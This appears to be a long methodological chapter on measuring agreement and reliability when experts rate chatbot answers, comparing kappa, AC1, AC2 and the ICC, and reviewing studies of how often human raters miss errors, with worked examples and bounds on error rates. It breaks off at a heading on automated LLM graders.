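In the invented study, the two raters gave the same score to every response. Researchers often report agreement as a sign that ratings can be trusted. It is some evidence of that, because when two experts score the same response differently, at least one of them must be wrong. But raters also agree when they miss the same errors or give almost everything a 5.

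Agreement differs from reliability, which is how well the scores separate better responses from worse ones despite differences between raters. If every score is a 5, agreement is perfect, but reliability cannot be measured because the scores do not distinguish between responses. Some common statistics mainly measure agreement and others mainly measure reliability, so they can give opposite results for the same ratings.

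### Kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is the percentage of responses on which two raters agree. Raters who scored at random would also agree sometimes, so Cohen's kappa and a newer statistic, AC1, both correct for chance:

coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two statistics differ only in how they calculate pₑ. If two raters judge whether each response is correct, then

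kappa: pₑ = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

AC1: pₑ = 2c(1 − c)

where c₁ and c₂ are the shares of responses that each rater calls correct, and c is their average.

Suppose the raters judge 100 responses as follows:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: error |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 96 | 2 |
| Rater A: error | 2 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 96% of the responses, and each rates 98% as correct. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = −0.02. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, which gives an AC1 of 0.96. The same 100 pairs of judgments therefore look slightly worse than chance by kappa and nearly perfect by AC1.

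Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced the AC1 statistic to avoid it. The paradox is common. In *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, a test of a checklist for describing recovery stories, one item had 98.8% agreement when raters repeated their ratings, but a kappa of 0.00. The paradox probably also contributed to the kappa of −0.006 in the study of peripheral artery disease, where most accuracy scores were 4s, although the experts disagreed on some answers.

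When objections are rare, kappa depends almost entirely on whether the raters object to the same responses. In the first three rows below, each rater objects to two of the 100 responses.

| Objections | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in common | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| One in common | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Both in common | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither rater objects to anything | 100% | undefined | 1 |

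In the last row, which matches the invented study, observed agreement and kappa's chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0. AC1's chance agreement is 0, so AC1 is 1.

Even AC1 can come out as undefined in software. For a scale with K categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula

pₑ = [π₁(1 − π₁) + … + π_K(1 − π_K)] / (K − 1)

where each π is the share of ratings in one category. If a program counts only the categories that appear in the data, K is 1 when every rating is the same, and the program divides by zero. This may be why the Norwegian table prints "NA" instead of an AC1 for items with complete agreement. A researcher can avoid the problem by telling the program how many steps the scale has.

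### Two ideas of chance

Kappa's chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater labeled responses "correct" at their usual rate without reading them. Two raters who each label 98% of responses "correct" would agree on about 96% by chance, so an observed agreement of 96% is no better than chance.

Gwet objects that only some ratings are guesses, made when raters do not know the answer. Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4c(1 − c), where c is the share of ratings that use one of the two labels. This estimate is 1 when raters use both labels equally often and 0 when they use only one. Gwet assumes that a guess leads to agreement half the time, so AC1's chance agreement is half the estimate, or 2c(1 − c).

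This makes sense if the raters are conscientious. But a rater who ticks "correct" every time without reading also uses only one label, and AC1 treats those ratings as if none were guesses. The model also assumes that every rating that isn't a guess is right, so it does not account for experts who are confident but wrong.

Kappa has a different weakness. Suppose that two raters each judge 98% of responses correctly, whether the responses are right or wrong, and make their mistakes independently. Gwet's equations then give these results:

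| Share of responses with an error | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The raters are equally good in every row, but kappa falls to 0 as the model's errors disappear. So a low kappa in a study of a very accurate model does not show that the raters were poor.

AC1 stays high in every row, but it would also be 0.96 for two people who each objected to a random 2% of the responses without reading them. Their kappa would be 0, as in the first row. So when no response contains an error, no agreement statistic can distinguish excellent raters from people who don't read the responses, because both pairs produce the same pattern of ratings.

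### An experiment with known answers

Statisticians have mostly argued about these coefficients using algebra and invented tables. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested them on real judgments with known answers. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments, varying the number of bars, the difficulty and how unevenly the right answers were distributed.

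Raters who had to guess were nearly always choosing between the two longest bars, so a guess was as likely to be right as wrong. The researchers therefore estimated lucky agreement as twice the number of times both raters chose the same wrong bar. They subtracted this from total agreement to get the agreement that was not due to luck.

| Sessions | Agreement not due to luck | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
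| All | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Right answers split 99 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Hardest (bars one pixel apart) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

On average, AC1 was much closer to the true figure than kappa was, especially when nearly all the right answers were the same, as they are when a model makes few mistakes. This is good evidence for AC1 as a measure of agreement, but on the hardest task it was far too high. Percentage agreement overstated the true figure by 13 percentage points on average, but it followed the differences between sessions more closely than any chance-corrected coefficient did.

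The experiment is less informative about scientific errors, because nobody had been taught a wrong length for the bar. Two doctors can agree on a false claim because they learned it from the same textbook, so raters can agree for reasons other than chance and still be wrong.

### One question can decide the ICC

For scales with several steps, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The previous use of an intraclass correlation, in calculating how many independent tests a study contains, compared responses to the same question. Here the coefficient compares different raters' scores for the same response:

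ICC = variance between responses / total variance

The total variance also includes variance from differences in raters' strictness and from their other disagreements. A high ICC therefore requires that raters score each response similarly and that different responses get different scores.

A common version, ICC(2,1), describes the scores of a single rater. For k raters and n responses, it is

ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E)/n)

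where R, C and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance. They measure the variation between responses, the variation between raters and the variation left over.

In the autism study, Akhund and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 1.000 for Gemini's accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.000 to 1.000. The published mean and standard deviation imply that Gemini scored 2 on one question and 3 on the other 23, so all the variation that the ICC depends on comes from one question. The next table calculates what the ICC would have been if fewer of the three raters had given that question a 2. The paper does not include this calculation.

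| Raters who gave the 2 | Questions with identical scores | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three (the actual result) | 24 of 24 | 1 |
| Two | 23 of 24 | 0.5 |
| One | 23 of 24 | 0 |
| None | 24 of 24 | undefined |

If two raters give the 2, R is 4/72 and both C and E are 1/72, so the ICC is (4 − 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. If only one does, all three mean squares are 1/72, so the numerator and the ICC are both 0. The ICC would then be as low as if the raters had scored at random, even though 71 of the 72 ratings would be 3s.

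The confidence interval does not reflect this. Resampling the 24 questions with replacement would omit the one imperfect question 36% of the time, leaving the ICC undefined. Akhund and colleagues attribute the perfect values to a ceiling effect, though their table also labels them "excellent".

Pooling several models can also create the variation that an ICC needs. Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, tested three models on 40 questions about a childhood bleeding disorder. Three doctors scored the 120 responses on seven criteria from 1 to 5. On six of the criteria, including medical accuracy and completeness, the doctors agreed on the score for every response, and the ICC was 1.000. For completeness, only Gemini 3 Flash's scores varied. GPT-5.3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 4.00 ± 0.00,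 so the ICC would have been undefined for either of them alone.

Such complete agreement is unusual, and Dinç and colleagues checked the raw data to confirm it did not come from averaging or filled-in values. On the seventh criterion, empathy, the doctors gave identical scores to only 47% of the responses, and the ICC was 0.51. Dinç and colleagues warn against treating the perfect ICCs as validation of their scale, because over 98% of the accuracy ratings were 4s or 5s.

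### Partial agreement and AC2

AC1 counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. AC2 extends it to give partial credit for scores that are close, which suits rating scales better. With the widely used quadratic weights, the credit for two scores on a scale with q steps is

credit = 1 − (difference between the scores)² / (q − 1)²

On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 get 0.94 of full credit, a 3 and a 5 get 0.75, and a 1 and a 5 get none. The observed agreement pₐ is now the average credit over all pairs of ratings. Chance agreement is

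pₑ = T / (q(q − 1)) × [π₁(1 − π₁) + … + π_q(1 − π_q)]

where T is the sum of the credits for all q² possible pairs of scores, which is 18.75 on a five-point scale. AC2 then uses the same formula as kappa and AC1 to combine pₐ and pₑ.

Scores near the top of a scale get so much partial credit that AC2 can be high even for random ratings. Suppose two raters each toss a coin for every response, giving a 5 for heads and a 4 for tails. They agree exactly half the time and are one point apart otherwise, so pₐ is 0.969. Chance agreement is 0.469, and AC2 is 0.94. The expected ICC is 0, because the scores contain no information about the responses. AC2 also drops to 0 if the program counts only the two steps the raters used, so its high value comes entirely from counting the unused steps.

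### Anaplastic thyroid cancer

Ratings of model answers about a rare and aggressive cancer show how far the ICC and AC2 can differ on real data. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026) asked five models 70 questions about anaplastic thyroid cancer. Three surgical oncologists, each with at least 15 years of experience, scored the 350 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy and three other criteria. They compared the responses with three international guidelines and accepted any answer that agreed with at least one of them.

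| Model | ICC for accuracy | AC2 for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| All five | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The difference was largest for the relevance of Gemini's answers, with an ICC of 0.00 and an AC2 of 0.81. The experts gave these answers similar marks, but their scores did not distinguish more relevant answers from less relevant ones.

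These ICCs describe the average of three experts' scores. The usual conversion for a single rater is

single-rater ICC = average ICC / (k − (k − 1) × average ICC)

which turns the overall 0.44 for accuracy into about 0.21. One expert's score for one response was therefore a poor guide to how it compared with the others. Comparisons between models can still work, because some of the noise cancels out over many questions, and Yasser and colleagues did find significant differences in accuracy.

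They argue that AC2 measures agreement more accurately because most scores were between 3.7 and 4.6. But each of these scores was an average over the three experts, and averages can be close together even when individual scores are not. If every individual score had been a 4 or a 5, an AC2 that counted all five steps of the scale would have been at least 0.88. The actual value was 0.64, which suggests that individual experts gave scores below 4 fairly often. If so, the low ICC is due partly to real disagreement and partly to the narrow range.

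### When low reliability comes from a narrow range

Ozcan and Allaf found an even larger gap in their study of orthodontic advice. The ICC for the average of three raters was 0.65 for comprehensiveness but only 0.03 for accuracy. Yet each pair of orthodontists gave accuracy scores within one point of each other on 90% to 98% of responses.

Ozcan and Allaf attribute the low ICC to restricted range, meaning the scores varied too little for the ICC to be informative. With 88% of the accuracy scores at 4 or 5, small disagreements between raters can outweigh the differences between responses. On this view, the orthodontists agreed well, but the scores had little reliability because the responses differed so little in rated accuracy.

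Agreement within one point is also easy to reach when raters use only part of the scale. If two raters each gave 12% threes, 60% fours and 28% fives at random, they would be within one point of each other 93% of the time, because only a 3 paired with a 5 is more than one point apart. The observed figures of 90% to 98% are therefore weak evidence that the orthodontists recognised the same qualities in the responses.

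Restricted range may not be the whole explanation either. For Claude and GPT-4o, accuracy scores averaged 0.44 points lower in Turkish than in English. If all three orthodontists had marked the Turkish responses down by about that much, the shared variation should have raised the ICC well above 0.03. They probably disagreed about how accurate the Turkish responses were. The researchers had already adjusted for strict and lenient raters by shifting their scores to a common average, which raised the mean ICC over all six criteria from 0.23 to 0.38. That adjustment cannot correct for disagreement about which responses are better.

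### What a high AC1 or AC2 can support

AC1 and AC2 remain usable when scores bunch at one end of a scale, while kappa and the ICC become unstable or undefined. This helps an evaluator who wants to know whether a second rater would have given similar marks. But when scores are bunched, a high AC1 or AC2 does not show that the raters can tell good responses from bad ones.

AC2 can be high even when one grader consistently scores higher than another. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM-based tool with human supervisors who rated the same 52 group sessions in Kenyan schools. The ICCs on six criteria ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, but AC2 was between 0.69 and 0.76 on three of them. One of the three was the session leader's skill, which the tool scored 0.87 standard deviations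 higher than the supervisors did. The human raters' AC2 with each other (0.42 to 0.60) was lower than the tool's AC2 with their combined score.

Verbal labels can make these coefficients sound more conclusive than they are. Yasser and colleagues describe their AC2 values as "moderate to substantial", terms from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, where 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. In the example with 96% agreement, the same ratings would be "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

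### Agreement on wrong answers

Agreement shows that raters reached the same judgment, but not that the judgment was valid. If two raters judge right and wrong responses equally well and make their mistakes independently, Gwet's model gives

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of responses that each rater judges correctly. The first term covers responses that both judge correctly, and the second covers those that both misjudge. Two raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of responses. So do two raters who are right only 10% of the time.

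Raters that bad are unlikely, but competent raters often share gaps in their knowledge. They may have trained in the same place, follow the same guideline or have learned the same outdated fact. For example, the three thyroid cancer experts all worked at one centre, and Yasser and colleagues told them to judge by the published guidelines instead of local practice.

Suppose 20 of 200 responses contain an error. Each of two raters catches half the errors and never objects to a correct response. The table compares raters who miss errors independently with raters who miss exactly the same ones.

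| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both raters catch | 5 | 10 |
| Errors only one rater catches | 10 | 0 |
| Errors both raters miss | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement | 95% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 1 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 1 |

The raters with shared misses agree perfectly by every measure, but twice as many errors go uncaught by both raters as when misses are independent. With independent misses, the researchers can use the ten disagreements to decide which responses to recheck, but shared misses produce no disagreements to prompt a recheck.

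Raters can also agree because they apply the same threshold for reporting a problem. In the study of the childhood bleeding disorder, all three doctors flagged the same two of 120 responses as unsafe, so kappa and AC1 were both 1.000. Dinç and colleagues describe concerns about four responses that none of the doctors flagged. In one of them, Claude wrote that steroid treatment typically lasts two to four weeks, while the guideline recommends no more than seven days for children who need it for bleeding that isn't life-threatening. The doctors may have had good reasons not to flag this response as unsafe, but perfect agreement doesn't show whether they were right.

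If the raters share a blind spot that covers every error in a study, even kappa doesn't show that they can detect errors. In the earlier example, both raters miss a withdrawn recommendation in two of the 30 responses. Agreement is 100%, AC1 is 1, and kappa and the ICC are undefined, just as they would be if all 30 responses were right.

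## When do human raters give full marks to wrong answers?

Two raters can miss the same error because neither knows the relevant fact, as with the withdrawn recommendation in the earlier example. They can also miss errors they know enough to spot, because they read too quickly or have biases that raise scores.

### Four biases that raise scores

Lenient raters consistently give higher scores than other raters do for the same work. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, measured leniency in graders of student essays with a relative of item response theory:

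ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − τ − δ − βₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of a score of k, θ is the writer's ability, τ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the task, and βₖ is how hard it is to get a k instead of the next lower score. A lenient rater has a low τ, which raises both correctness and terminology scores. Raising θ by one unit has the same effect on the scores as lowering τ by one unit, so researchers can detect leniency only by comparing raters with each other, which doesn't work if all the raters are equally lenient. The perfect scores in the invented study could come from excellent models and strict raters, or from mediocre models and lenient raters.

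Because of the halo effect, a response with flawless terminology may get an undeserved 5 for correctness, and a correct response may get a 5 for terminology despite a misused word. A bad first impression can also lower scores unfairly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to check LLM responses for ten kinds of error. Some responses answered a different request from the one shown. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the request.

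In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed over three rounds of evaluation with several LLMs that evaluators often failed to distinguish correctness from relevance, bias and consistency. The evaluators also relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites evidence that reviewers judge each criterion less well when they assess several at once.

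Anchoring means starting from an answer someone else supplied and adjusting it too little. A rater who would have said a drug's usual dose is 5 mg if asked beforehand may accept 50 mg after reading it in an answer. Anchoring mainly raises correctness scores, but a plausible wrong term can also keep the rater from thinking of the right one.

Expectation bias is the tendency to see what one expects to see. A rater who has just read 25 good responses in a row, or who learns that a famous model wrote the next one, may read it less critically and score it higher on both criteria.

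### Experts who follow wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that combined anchoring with expectation. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

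| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions raised the scores in the first column, so the drop overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no suggestion. Even so, the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

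Text from a chatbot can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

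Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Warnings can make physicians more careful. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

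All these doctors were making diagnoses, and people may be more critical when they are grading. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives some support for this. Physicians were much more likely to rate an LLM's response as neutral or negative when it was biased, but their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. A rater may therefore mark down a wrong answer without being able to correct it.

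### Can raters tell who wrote the answer?

Researchers usually try to prevent expectation bias by hiding the models' names from raters (blinding). This removes any effect of a model's reputation if raters cannot recognise its style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 healthcare professionals read replies to patients' messages, ten by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They correctly identified GPT's replies 73% of the time but the doctors' replies only 50% of the time, so they also mistook many human replies for GPT's.

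Most evaluations compare several models and include no human answers, so raters know that a chatbot wrote every answer. Blinding cannot remove any belief they hold that chatbots are usually right or usually wrong.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They instructed 2023 models to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the responses without seeing the instructions, and the researchers checked a subset to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

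| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses probably had the most errors, yet the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if all their objections were right, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the wrong authoritative responses, compared with 57% of the wrong cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 300 responses across all the instructions tested and knew what the experiment was about. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to check.

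Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Jargon did affect satisfaction in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, but those used circular explanations rather than false ones.

The crowdworkers were not experts, and specialists would probably do better. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions asked.

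### A second team rates the same definitions

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of a 2022 study by August and colleagues to test whether a new pair of raters would find the same errors as the original pair. It drew on the 2022 study, in which raters had assessed 300 scientific definitions written by three older language systems. The new raters, two doctoral students of psychology, judged whether each definition contained factually incorrect information and, if so, rated the error's severity from 1 to 4.

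| Definitions judged incorrect | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one rater | 60% | 78% |
| By both raters | 40% | 54% |
| By both: SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| By both: GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| By both: DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original raters found large differences between the systems and rated the SVM reranker clearly the best. The new raters found almost no differences and marked the most errors in the SVM reranker's definitions. The two new raters also agreed less on whether a definition was wrong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, compared with 0.59 for the original raters (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For severity, alpha fell from 0.55 to 0.13.

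Either the original raters missed many errors by the SVM reranker, or the new raters objected to many correct definitions. The second is at least part of the explanation, because the new raters said they had marked definitions down for being vague or incomplete. The first is also possible, because the original raters had helped write the 2022 paper, which introduced the SVM reranker. If they could tell which system had written a definition, expectation bias may have led them to score the reranker's definitions too generously.

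Florescu and colleagues had estimated that the task would take six hours, but the new raters reported taking about three on average, or 36 seconds per definition. They looked things up only sometimes, mostly for biology and chemistry.

Specialists agreed with each other more. Two medical students rated 174 medical definitions with an alpha of 0.68, and two physics experts rated 42 physics definitions with an alpha of 0.79. Both physics experts judged 93% of their definitions to be wrong. But they disagreed about how severe the errors were (alpha 0.37), so specialists may not agree on whether an error deserves a 4 or a 2.

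Expertise in one field may not help raters much in judging answers from another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify.

### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity, the share of wrong responses that raters mark down, is to plant errors and count how many the raters find. Medical journals have done this with their own reviewers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a later study in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522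 reviewers for the *BMJ* read each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

In a *BMJ* trial, peer reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, a long time by the standards of chatbot studies. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which covers that trial, pooled four trials of training, feedback or mentoring and found no improvement in the quality of reviews, although the estimate was imprecise.

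The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because someone who has found two fatal flaws may see no need to list the rest. Finding 30% of the errors also doesn't mean marking down only 30% of the papers. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, the chance of finding at least one is 96%. At the same detection rate, a rater has only a 30% chance of finding the error in a response that contains just one.

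In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) planted at most one error in each clinical note. For some notes, they wrote a wrong answer from a medical exam question into the description of the patient. For others, medical students replaced a term in a real hospital note with a similar but wrong one that contradicted at least two other parts of the note. Two doctors then judged whether each note contained an error and, if so, which sentence was wrong.

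| Type of error | Doctor 1 detected | Doctor 2 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 72% |
| Next step in management | 83% | 69% |
| Treatment | 72% | 73% |
| Choice of drug | 80% | 82% |
| Organism causing the illness | 73% | 43% |

Converting the published percentages to whole numbers of notes gives overall detection rates of 81% for the first doctor and 72% for the second. But each doctor pointed to the right sentence in only 66% of the notes with errors. In the rest of the notes they flagged, they objected to something else and missed the real error.

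These doctors knew their task was to find an error. Raters who score correctness, terminology and clarity at once may be less alert to errors. The notes also contained clues, since a wrong diagnosis conflicts with the patient's symptoms, whereas a false claim in a chatbot's general answer may not conflict with anything else in the text.

### Errors that experts do catch

Radiologists did even better at checking reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted errors such as omissions, insertions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report, so fast reading is not always careless.

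Clinicians also find errors that nobody planted. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records. According to one summary, a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The relevant blood test had not yet been done.

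In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed it, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, did not. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, and that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

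In most of these cases, the experts could compare the text with a record or with their own knowledge of the patient. Raters of chatbot answers usually have to rely on memory or find a source themselves. Their sensitivity could therefore be well below the 80% to 90% that radiologists reached, but this depends on the questions and the raters.

### The upper bound when raters miss errors

The upper bounds given earlier assumed a sensitivity of 100%. If a share p of responses contain an error and the raters mark down a share s of those, then a response loses marks with probability ps. The upper bound is the value of p that satisfies

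(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s

which is the earlier bound divided by the sensitivity. For 30 independent responses, the bound rises from 9.5% to 19% if the raters catch half of the wrong responses, and to 38% if they catch a quarter.

If raters catch only 25% of wrong answers, ten perfect scores put no upper bound on a model's error rate at 95% confidence. A model that got every answer wrong would still receive ten perfect scores 5.6% of the time.

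When several raters read each response, s is the share of wrong responses that at least one of them marks down. For the two raters in the earlier example, who each catch half of the errors, s is 75% if they miss errors independently and 50% if they miss the same ones. With 30 responses, the corresponding bounds are 12.7% and 19%.

The formula assumes that raters never mark down a correct response. If they sometimes do, a perfect result is less likely at every error rate, so the true bound is somewhat lower than the calculated one.

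### How strongly a perfect result favours an error-free model

An evaluator may also want to compare two specific hypotheses, such as that a model makes no errors and that 10% of its responses contain one. If raters raise no false alarms, an error-free model always gets perfect scores. A model with errors in 10% of its responses gets 30 perfect scores with probability (1 − 0.1s)³⁰, where s is the probability that raters catch an error. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or how many times more probable the result is under the first hypothesis.

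| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the error rate | Likelihood ratio for no errors against 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 24 to 1 |
| 80% | 11.9% | 12 to 1 |
| 50% | 19.0% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 30% | 31.7% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 25% | 38.0% | 2.1 to 1 |

If an evaluator considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the study, a perfect result from raters who catch every error would raise the probability that the model is error-free from 50% to 96%. If the raters caught only 30% of errors, the probability would rise to 71%. Raters who give everything a 5 catch no errors, so the probability would stay at 50% however many responses they scored.

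The experiments above found detection rates from under 10% to nearly 90%, depending on the readers, the text and the kind of error, so they do not give a single value of s for the formula. Planting errors in the study itself gives a more relevant estimate of s.

### What missing false alarms suggest

Perfect scores are also some evidence about the raters. Careful raters sometimes fault a correct response because they misread it, misremember a fact or dislike the wording. Suppose they do this for 5% of correct responses. If the ratings are independent, the chance that all 60 correctness ratings in the invented study would still be perfect is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the two raters always fault the same responses, there are effectively only 30 ratings, and the chance is about 21%.

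Ordinary panels seem to raise such objections. In the study of peripheral artery disease, every response lost a mark for accuracy from at least one of the seven experts, and some of those deductions were probably mistaken.

A table without a single lost mark therefore suggests raters who rarely object. Raters who rarely object to right responses also tend to let more wrong ones pass, and signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, describes this trade-off. Suppose that each response gives the rater an impression of how suspicious it is. For right responses, the impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong responses, the curve has the same shape but its mean is higher by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the rater can tell wrong from right. The rater takes marks off when the impression exceeds a threshold c.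 Then

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

sensitivity = Φ(d′ − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The table gives the sensitivity for three levels of skill.

| False alarm rate | d′ = 1 | d′ = 1.5 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 26% | 44% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% | 59% | 96% |

At d′ = 1.5, a rater who faults only 1% of right responses catches 20% of wrong ones. Another rater with the same skill but a lower threshold for finding fault faults 10% of right responses and catches 59% of wrong ones.

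The figures that Ben Abacha and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of d′ for real doctors. They imply that over 90% of the notes the two doctors read contained an error. The first doctor wrongly faulted 7 of 17 correct notes, and the second 6 of 22. Their estimated d′ values are about 1.1 and 1.2, so they were about equally skilled, and the first caught more errors mainly by objecting more readily. If either had objected so rarely that they wrongly faulted only 1% of correct notes, they would, under the model, have caught little more than a tenth of the errors. With only 39 correct notes in total, though, the true d′ could easily be 0.7 or 1.5.

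A lack of false alarms is weaker evidence of poor sensitivity when the errors are clear-cut or the raters are very skilled. Most radiologists would readily flag a report that names the left lung in one sentence and the right lung in the next, and a pharmacist may recognise a tenfold overdose immediately. At d′ = 4, a rater with a false alarm rate of 1% still catches 95% of errors. The pharmacist may have a much lower d′ for claims that are slightly too broad or that rely on a guideline that changed last month.

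## Do automated graders overlook errors too?

Many researchers now use an LLM to score responses because experts take so long to read them. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) estimates that one model's answers to 40 detailed clinical cases can fill 400 to 500 pages. An LLM can score thousands of such answers, and the upper bound on the error rate falls as the number of responses grows. But an automated grader also misses some errors, and scoring more responses does not raise its sensitivity.

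### How an LLM scores a response

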